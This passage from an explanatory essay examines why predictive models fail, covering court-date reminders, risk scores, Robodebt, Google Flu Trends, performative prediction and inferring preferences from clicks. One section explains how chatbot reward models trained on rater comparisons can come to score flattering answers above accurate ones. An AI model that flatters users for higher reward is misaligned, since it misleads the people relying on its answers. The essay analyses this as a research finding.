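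Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, extended the test to more serious charges. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive texts or not. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1 per cent of the clients without texts and 9.7 per cent of those with them. By the end of the experiment, 6.6 per cent of clients without texts and 5.2 per cent of those with them had been jailed for missing court. The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. They prevented about a fifth of the warrants, so reminders didn't fix a large majority of the absences.

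Some other trials have found smaller effects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier experiments with texts. Two, including New York's, found large reductions in missed dates. Two found smaller reductions, and one, with 946 defendants, found slightly more warrants among people who got a text, but all three of these results could have been due to chance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) cites a broader review in which reminders improved attendance in 11 of 12 studies, with missed dates falling by 11 to 61 per cent. Reminders probably help in most places, but a court can't assume it will get New York's result.

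Free transport has been less effective at getting defendants to court. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Seattle that gave transit cards to defendants leaving jail on randomly chosen days. Of those with a card, 47 per cent missed their first scheduled pretrial hearing, compared with 42 per cent of those without one. Some of the cards held only $15, which many people spent before their hearing. But even a pass for two to three months of free travel made no difference, as 49 per cent missed the hearing in both groups. Holders of this pass took nearly one trip a day on average, so many of them were using it.

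The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the trial after 468 of a planned 4,000 people, and the results can't rule out a reduction of as much as 15 points from the longer pass. But a health-care study reported by Healthcare Dive had a similar result. Two medical practices in Philadelphia offered some patients free rides to their appointments. Only 26 per cent accepted, and 36.5 per cent of those offered a ride missed their appointment, compared with 36.7 per cent of the others.

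People who blame transport may be telling the truth despite these results. Someone without a ride may also lack child care or a free morning, and a bus pass solves only the first problem. That would fit the survey in which most people gave several reasons.

### What a risk score cannot tell a judge

Suppose two courts each have 1,000 defendants with a risk score of 30 per cent, and 300 in each court miss their court date. The model is perfectly calibrated for these defendants in both courts.

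| Reason for missing court | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot the date | 240 | 60 |
| Had no transport | 40 | 200 |
| Fled | 20 | 40 |

Suppose also that texts prevent half of the absences due to forgetting, and free rides prevent half of those due to lack of transport. Texts would then prevent 120 absences in Court A but only 30 in Court B, while rides would prevent 20 in Court A and 100 in Court B. Jailing everyone would prevent nearly all the absences in either court, but 700 of the people jailed in each would have come anyway.

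Even if a more accurate model correctly named the 300 people in advance, a judge would still not know whether to send a text, arrange a ride or keep somebody in jail. Liu and colleagues argue that developers test most of these systems for accuracy, but an organisation needs to know how its decisions will change what happens to people. They propose studying the prediction, the decision and the outcome together.

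A randomised trial can show which remedy works, and where it works best, without anyone recording why each person stayed away. In New York, text reminders cut missed court dates by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points among everyone else. Because texts are cheap, a court can send them to every defendant without predicting who will forget. The court may then need to revise its risk scores. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that tools trained on people who got no reminders may overestimate the risk for people who do.

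### Opioid scores and thin credit files

Doctors and pharmacists across the United States see a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids, painkillers such as morphine. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) examines NarxCare, the dominant product. Factors that raise a score include travelling a long way to a doctor or pharmacy and having several prescribers, because both can be signs of "doctor shopping", or visiting one doctor after another to obtain drugs. But rural patients also travel far and people with serious illnesses see many specialists, and the score doesn't take these reasons into account.

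Pozzi retells the story of Kathryn, who had severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. A hospital discharged her without explanation while she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient because of a high score she hadn't known existed. The company says its scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks a reputation for overprescribing, and possibly the loss of a licence. So even when a doctor knows why a patient needs the drugs, a high score gives the doctor a reason to ignore that knowledge. One story can't show how often this happens, and outsiders can't check the scores because the method is secret.

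In lending, the missing information is often an applicant's credit history. People who have rarely borrowed have what lenders call a thin credit file. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, half have a 4 per cent chance of default and half have a 16 per cent chance. In the first group, long credit histories let a model tell the safe applicants from the risky ones. In the second, the files are thin, so the model assigns everyone a 10 per cent chance. A lender that accepts risks of up to 8 per cent will approve the 500 safe applicants in the first group and nobody in the second.

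The scores are calibrated in both groups and the omission adds only noise, but all the noise is in one group, so 500 safe borrowers go without a loan. The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found a real case of this in US mortgage lending. Credit scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their files held less information, not because the scoring model fitted them badly. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half the gap in approval rates.

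### Collecting more data

One response is that developers should record whatever is missing. This could work fairly well for thin credit files, because a lender could, with an applicant's consent, add rent and phone bill payments, which are closely related to whether somebody repays a loan.

The reasons for missed court dates are much harder to record. To learn why Joan didn't come, a court would need to know about her shifts, her children, her sister's health and her bus route, and for Jack it would need to know the rules of his shelter. Even a simple new field can be missing more often for some groups than others. Only about 11 per cent of people in the New York study gave the police a phone number, and people in neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to give one. Fishbane and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers asked less often there or residents trusted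 the police less. A model trained on that field would have a new omission related to group membership.

Collecting such data also means watching people more closely, and some would avoid whoever keeps the records. Fishbane and colleagues cite research finding that people with open warrants already stay away from hospitals and regular jobs for fear of arrest. If courts started to draw on medical or employment records, more defendants would have a reason to avoid those places.

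More data may not supply the missing context. According to Pozzi, the factors behind opioid scores include a patient's criminal history and any history of sexual abuse. This information is intrusive to record and still doesn't explain why someone drove 50 miles to a pharmacy.

A court can often get the information it needs by asking, without storing the answer for a model. The texts in Santa Clara asked clients to confirm that they would attend. Judges issued warrants for 2.9 per cent of those who confirmed and 16.8 per cent of those who didn't. The trial can't show whether confirming made people more likely to come, but a lawyer could phone the clients who hadn't replied and ask what the problem was.

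### Whether people who see the context judge better

A defender of risk scores can reply that people who know more don't necessarily decide better. The New York bail study supports this, since a model using only the file predicted missed court dates better than judges who could see the defendants and hear from their lawyers. Gouldin writes that judges tend to overestimate the risks defendants pose and, because they dislike taking risks themselves, jail or restrict too many defendants.

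A judge can also hear an explanation without acting on it. Candace, one of the people interviewed in Lake County, had no driving licence, lived across the state border and relied on her working parents for lifts. She told the judge she could be there by 3 p.m. By her account, he said that wasn't soon enough and issued a warrant.

In an online experiment by Fishbane and colleagues, members of the public thought that missing a court date was more deliberate than missing a doctor's appointment, a bill or another obligation. For missing court, 43 per cent preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to a heavier penalty, compared with 65 per cent for the other obligations. In a second experiment, 82 per cent of people who first wrote down one way somebody might miss court by accident preferred reminders or clearer paperwork, compared with 63 per cent of those who wrote nothing.

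This is a good argument against letting a judge adjust each score according to an impression of the defendant, but a weaker one against choosing a remedy based on what is generally known about why people miss court. Fishbane and colleagues showed the old and new summons forms to 145 criminal justice professionals, more than half of them prosecutors, and to 301 members of the public. Sixty-nine per cent of the professionals correctly expected the new form to bring more people to court, compared with 47 per cent of the public. The professionals had volunteered, so they may be keener on reform than their colleagues. New York has since given the new form to everyone it summons, so nobody has to guess why a particular defendant might stay away.

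## Whether behaviour is regular and stays the same

Premise 5 combines three claims, any of which can be false while the others are true. The first is regularity, which means that a person acts much the same from one week to the next. The second is stability, which means that the features that were associated with an outcome last year are still associated with it this year. The third is that people don't change their behaviour in response to the model.

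Joan Pruitt's hours vary from week to week, so her behaviour isn't regular. A model could still be right about her if households with changing hours have payment errors as often as they did before. The behaviour of a clerk on a fixed salary is regular, but a model could be wrong about him the month after a benefit rule changes.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

The costliest known failure from assuming that behaviour is regular is Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to decide who had received too much in benefits. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Robodebt Royal Commission, 2023; overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, 2023) explains that the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared every fortnight with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax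 office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, a computer divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights, often across the whole tax year.

Suppose someone earns 1,300 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 | $16,900 in total |
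| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $650 | $650 | $16,900 in total |

The average gives the right total for the year but the wrong income for all 26 fortnights. In the second half of the year, her truthful reports of zero make it look as if she hid earnings. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (an invented rule), the computer would calculate that she had been overpaid $275 in each of those 13 fortnights and bill her for $3,575. The real scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty.

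This is close to what happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Her case was not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the commission and described the results on the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over a tax year, compared with about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Governments had encouraged recipients for decades to take casual and part-time work, so irregular earnings were partly a result of official policy.

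Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax and benefit records, but staff used a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average was accurate. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who went through the online system.

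Failing to send payslips, or confirming a yearly total, was not evidence of a steady income. Officials defended averages as the best available evidence and said they used them only when people failed to provide anything better. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. The reviews went back about five years, while the department's own website told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Other people replied and confirmed that the yearly total was correct, without any warning that the computer would then average it.

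Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. In 2014 the government's own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with this. In 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned the same amount each fortnight, over exactly the period the employer had given. This advice made the assumption of regularity explicit, and in November the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. The commission judged the scheme cruel, unfair and illegal.

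The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A first class action paid out about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Lawyers appealed that settlement after the commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. These payments were due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

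The royal commission recommended that the agencies document the basis for their assumptions when they propose such measures, so that the finance department can test them. This would help, but it may not be enough, since the 2014 advice was already in writing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman.

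A machine-learning model given only yearly totals couldn't have distinguished a steady earner from someone who lost her job in January either. But if its labels had come from properly investigated cases, training would at least have shown how often a mismatch meant an overpayment.

### Google Flu Trends

Distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use. Sometimes only the mix of people changes, as when a clinic starts to see more elderly patients. In the more troublesome case, the same features come to predict different outcomes, and the assumption that behaviour stays the same fails.

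Google Flu Trends is the classic example. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from Google searches, how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Official figures took a week or two to appear, whereas search data was available within a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a computer compared 50 million common searches with past flu figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. On held-out data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

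Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came in spring rather than winter, and Google then revised the system. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice as many flu-related visits as the official figures showed. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

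They suggest two main causes. With 50 million searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches matched by coincidence, including ones about high school basketball, which has its season in winter. Google's engineers removed those, but the model probably still detected winter as well as flu. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and, later, to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have led people who didn't have flu to search for it more. Outsiders couldn't confirm this, because Google never published the 45 searches.

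A forecast based only on official flu figures that were already weeks old had an average error more than a third smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to less than half of Google's, so the search data contained useful information. But it needed regular correction against the official figures, even though Google Flu Trends had seemed to make those figures less necessary. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

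### The pandemic in an emergency department

COVID-19 changed who went to hospital and why. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on a model they had trained on visits from before the pandemic to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Given one patient who was admitted and one who was sent home, the model ranked them correctly 85.6 per cent of the time before the pandemic and 82.6 per cent during it.

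This is a small loss for such an upheaval, which suggests that models did not simply collapse in 2020. Somebody with chest pain and low blood pressure needed a bed in either year. But a model can still rank patients fairly well while raising too many alarms. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 24 US hospitals. Alerts rose by 43 per cent as the first COVID-19 patients arrived, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients overall. Fever had been a sign of bacterial infection, and now it was often a sign of the new virus. The study did not count how many alerts were wrong, and some of those patients were certainly in danger, but the University of Michigan's hospital still switched the model off.

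The model had other problems besides the pandemic. Liu and colleagues cite a test at a hospital outside its developer's control, where it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

A well-written application letter that answered the job description point by point used to be a sign that the applicant would be good at the job, partly because it took effort to write. A model trained on old applications would learn this association, and would still score such letters highly after chatbots had made them almost effortless to write.

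Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared hiring before and after chatbots on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before chatbots, employers would pay noticeably more for a worker who sent a tailored application, but afterwards they would not.

The economists built a model of the market to simulate hiring if letters revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This is an extreme case, since some letters may still be informative. But real employers did stop paying for the signal, which suggests that they noticed the change. A screening model with fixed weights would keep scoring letters the same way until somebody retrained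 it on newer applications and their outcomes.

The applicants in this example changed their letters because writing had become easy, and they would have done so even if no employer had used a model to screen them.

### When the prediction changes the data

People do sometimes respond to the model itself, or to what an organisation does with its predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a mathematical form. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution *D* of people and outcomes, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on it. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, the distribution is *D*(θ), and the quantity to minimise is

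performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on *D*(θ)

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Each new model is the one with the lowest loss on data that the previous model helped to produce:

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data that results from its use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that results from its own use. Retraining can settle on a stable model that is not optimal.

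Suppose a court gives the same predicted risk to a large group of defendants with identical files. If nobody gets a reminder, 36 per cent miss their court date. The court spends more on texts and phone calls when the predicted risk is higher, so each extra percentage point of predicted risk lowers the share who miss their date by 0.8 percentage points. The loss for each defendant is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a missed date and 0 otherwise.

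| Predicted risk in use | Share who then miss court | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7.2% | 0.150 |
| 7.2% | 30.2% | 0.264 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.138 |

The first model, trained on the old records, predicts that 36 per cent of people will miss their court date. The court sends so many reminders that only 7.2 per cent do. Retrained on this result, the model predicts 7.2 per cent, the court cuts back on reminders, and absences rise to 30.2 per cent. Further retraining leads to absences of 11.8, 26.6 and 14.8 per cent, and the swings shrink until the model settles at 20 per cent, where its prediction matches the outcome and retraining no longer changes it.

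Yet a prediction of 30 per cent would lead to a lower loss and fewer missed court dates. Retraining never arrives at 30 per cent, because when 12 per cent of people in the data miss court, a prediction of 12 per cent fits the data better. To find the better prediction, the court would have to compare what happens under different predictions, perhaps by trying them out, instead of using only the latest records.

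Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the example, the response has to be less than one point for every point of predicted risk. If it were 1.2 points, the swings would grow. They also showed that, under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the optimal one when the response is weak, so an organisation whose predictions barely affect anyone can safely retrain in the usual way.

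The optimal prediction here is about 29 per cent, but it isn't calibrated, since only about 13 per cent of people would then miss court. A court that wanted to improve attendance would do better to choose the number of reminders directly and keep the forecast calibrated. A low loss doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a model can also lower its loss through self-fulfilling predictions, which help to bring about the outcome they forecast. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that performative effects place new responsibilities on developers and regulators, and that fairness researchers have largely neglected them.

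### Gaming and real improvement

When people know what a model rewards, some will try to score better. Suppose a lender's records show that 5 per cent of applicants with at least $1,000 in savings default, compared with 15 per cent of those with less. There are 1,000 applicants in each group. Once applicants learn that the model uses this threshold, 500 people in the second group raise their savings above $1,000.

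The 500 applicants have the same bank balance on the day they apply, whether they saved the money or borrowed it from a relative for a day. If they borrowed it, they are gaming the model, and 15 per cent of them will still default. The group with savings then has 125 defaults among 1,500 people, or 8.3 per cent, and the model is no longer calibrated. If they saved it and the savings help them through a bad month, their risk might fall to 5 per cent, in which case the model stays accurate and everybody gains.

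Even honest saving might not make a borrower more likely to repay. If people with savings repay because they tend to have steady jobs, then $1,000 in the bank won't make someone with an unsteady job any safer to lend to. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing a model that encourages improvement requires knowing which features cause the outcome. Prediction doesn't require this knowledge, so a model can predict very well and still encourage effort that doesn't improve the outcome.

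Sometimes people other than those being scored respond to the scoring. Colombia used a household poverty score to decide who could get certain social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a suspicious number of households began to score just within the limit around the time local officials obtained the formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians influenced the scores, not just poor families adjusting their answers.

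One defence is to keep the formula secret, but then honest people can't find out how to improve or challenge a mistake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tests an alternative in a field experiment in Kenya. It estimates how hard each kind of behaviour is to fake and puts less weight on those that are easy to fake. When people knew the rules, this method led to better decisions than ordinary training. However, it requires an estimate of how hard each behaviour is to fake, and faking something can quickly become easier, as ChatGPT has shown.

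### How predictable lives are

Even if nobody reacts and nothing in society changes, a person's future may be hard to predict from their past. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had just collected data at age 15 that outsiders had not yet seen.

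The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables recorded up to the time the child was nine. The teams had to predict six things at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the main carer had taken job training. The organisers gave the teams the answers for half of the families, withheld the rest, and used three-eighths of the families for the final test.

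The score was a version of R², which compares a model's errors with those of somebody who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their typical errors were therefore only about 11 per cent and 2.5 per cent smaller, respectively, than those from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables, chosen by a researcher who knew the field, did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used many methods, but their predictions tended to be wrong for the same families.

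A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose a model identifies 100 families, out of 1,000, that each have a 20 per cent chance of eviction, while the other 900 each have a 5 per cent chance. Its R² is only about 0.03, but a charity that can help 100 families would reach 20 of the 65 facing eviction by using it, compared with six or seven if it chose at random. The same model would be a poor reason to do anything harmful to those 100 families, because 80 of them won't be evicted.

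Some of the organisers then went back to ask why the predictions had failed. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length. They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = irreducible error + learning error

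Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with the best possible rule based on the recorded features. Families with the same record at age nine can have different lives by age 15 because of later events, things the survey never asked about, or answers too crude to capture what mattered. Learning error is the gap between the best possible rule and the one a computer finds. It is likely to be large when there are 12,942 variables and only about 2,100 families to learn from.

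The distinction helps in judging whether newer technology would change the result. The teams competed in 2017, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Better methods and data from more families could reduce the learning error, but they can't give a model information about a death or a new teacher that comes after the last interview. Forty interviews can show how such events disrupt a prediction, but not how much of the total error each one accounts for.

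National registers cover far more people. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used Danish records of millions of people's health, education, work, income and addresses, dated to the day. They treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Their model scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, about 11 per cent better than the methods they compared it with.

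That is progress, but death in middle age depends heavily on age and illness, and registers record both well. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same data would predict an eviction or a teenager's perseverance. The score also isn't directly comparable with R². Its square is about 0.17, which is very roughly in the range of the Challenge's better results.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies nearly a decade of data from a system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They argue that the state could have targeted help just as efficiently using only facts about pupils' schools and districts, because these surroundings accounted for much of what made individual pupils' outcomes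 predictable.

Other behaviour is far more regular. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, analysed three months of phone records from 50,000 people. They calculated, from how repetitive each person's movements were, that an ideal method could correctly predict somebody's location, to the nearest phone mast, up to 93 per cent of the time on average. This held even for people who regularly travelled long distances.

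The figure is an upper limit, not a score that any model had achieved, and much of it comes from people staying where they are. Somebody who is at home at 2 a.m. will probably still be there at 3 a.m. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2018) found in *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* that people's next location is much harder to predict when they do move. Between 20 and 25 per cent of moves were to a place the person had not yet visited during the study.

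A phone company can use people's habits to predict which masts will be busy tomorrow morning, at least in an ordinary week. But in the spring of 2020, when governments told people to stay at home, a model trained on the previous winter's commutes would have wrongly predicted that millions of them would travel to work.

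## Whether choices show what people want

Premise 6 is that choices show what people want. Economists call this idea revealed preference and associate it with Paul Samuelson, who worked it out in the 1930s and 1940s. A social network that predicts which posts people will click usually then shows them more of the same, on the assumption that they click on what they want to see. A phone company can predict which masts will be busy without this premise, because it doesn't need to know whether commuters enjoy the journey.

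*Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) describes how the idea that choices show what people want entered computing as a way to save money. Many users won't say which search results were good, so designers recorded which ones they clicked and called this "implicit feedback". This works fairly well in a search engine, because the user has typed in what they are looking for. Designers later used the same signals to recommend things nobody had asked for, even though a click is then the only evidence of what the user wants.

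### Turning clicks into an objective

A typical feed algorithm predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and ranks posts by the total. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and lingering on one for two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Twitter, now called X, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues.

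Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. For a political insult, the chances are 2 per cent and 3 per cent. If likes have a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 27, the photograph scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235 and the insult scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83. With equal weights of 1, the photograph ranks higher, with 0.105 against 0.05. The user's behaviour is the same under both weightings, so the ranking depends on an engineer's judgement of how much a reply reveals about what somebody wants.

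### The noisy-rational model

Researchers who want to infer the value people place on things, rather than just count clicks, often use a formula that allows for mistakes. If option *i* has value *v*ᵢ to a person, the chance that they choose it is proportional to exp(β × *v*ᵢ):

P(choose *i*) = exp(β*v*ᵢ) / [exp(β*v*₁) + … + exp(β*v*ₙ)]

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one option is worth 2 and the other 1, somebody with a β of 0 chooses at random, somebody with a β of 1 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, and somebody with a β of 5 does so 99 per cent of the time. This is the noisy-rational model. With two options, A and B, it simplifies to

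P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(*v*_A − *v*_B))]

Chatbot developers use the two-option form, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, to train reward models. A reward model is a program that scores possible answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 per cent of raters pick answer A over answer B, A's score ends up about 1 higher than B's (taking β as 1). The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

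The formula assumes that wants are fixed, so *v* doesn't change over time or in response to the system. It also requires a known choice set, because the denominator sums over every option the person had. It treats errors as random, too. Occasional misreadings by a rater do little harm, but if most raters share a weakness, the fitted *v* will include it as something they value.

Suppose raters would, on reflection, value an accurate answer 1 point more than a flattering one, but flattery adds 2 points to an answer's appeal when they choose. They will then pick the flattering answer 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model will score it 1 point higher than the accurate one, however many comparisons it is trained on. Raters who firmly disagree with one another could produce the same 73 per cent, and a single score can't represent their disagreement.

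### Options the person never had

A shopper buys bread B every week because bread A is always out of stock. A developer who doesn't know this builds a noisy-rational model in which both breads are available. With β equal to 1, the model starts with even odds that she values A 1 point more than B or B 1 point more than A. Each purchase of B is 73 per cent likely if she prefers B and 27 per cent if she prefers A, so it multiplies the odds that she prefers B by about 2.7. After five purchases, the odds are about 148 to 1. If the model had listed only B as available, buying B would have been certain either way and the odds would have stayed even.

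Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A shop's records show what it stocked, but not what a customer failed to notice. This omission is similar to the missing child care in Joan's court file.

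The researchers used simulations to measure the damage done when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. A simulated person picked a route across a grid that contained lava, and a simulated robot inferred from that choice how much the person minded lava and long walks. In most runs, having the wrong list of routes made no difference to what the robot then did. The bad cases occurred mainly when the best route wasn't open to the person and the person also had routes that the robot didn't know about. The average loss was then about nine times as large as in the next worst type of error. In one such case, the person took the better of two terrible routes. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava.

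Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. That wouldn't help with the bread, where the mistake is assuming one option too many. Their other suggestion, that a robot could check the list of options with the person, would work better.

### Wants and mistakes

Even with the right choice set, a puzzling choice can mean that someone wants something unusual or that they made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

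The paper illustrates the problem with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the game and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite motives lead to the same call.

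The paper treats behaviour as the product of two unknowns: a person's wants and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the behaviour whatever the wants were. Watching the person for longer doesn't help identify their wants, since the proof already assumes we know what the person would do in every situation.

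Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails for inferring what people want from their behaviour, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts as they do. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. A third is that they want the opposite and always fail to get it. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation would be longer, because it would have to state how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and call it a conjecture.

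Getting an answer requires what the paper calls normative assumptions, about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The noisy-rational model is a strong assumption of this kind. Another is that people want what they say they want after thinking it over. It would also help to see how Alice made her decision, for instance whether it depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. People make assumptions like these about each other all the time and often agree, so the result doesn't mean that wants are unknowable. But a developer who infers wants from clicks has already decided which clicks, if any, count as mistakes.

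### When a longer visit is a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the researchers openly side with the reflective one. The platform's only goal is to make users happy, but it can measure only how long they stay.

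A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self enjoys the posts. Each is worth *v* on average, compared with *W* for whatever else the user could be doing, and after each post there is a probability *q* that the reflective self wants to continue. In the second phase it has had enough, but each post has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self into looking at another. On average:

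posts per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table uses invented values of 1.5 for *v* and 1 for *W*.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
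| Harder to stop scrolling | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average visit from 10 posts to about 14, but one raises the user's benefit from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. A test that measures only visit length can't distinguish them. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to leave, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. But Kleinberg and colleagues also describe content that becomes both more enjoyable and harder to put down, and in that case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

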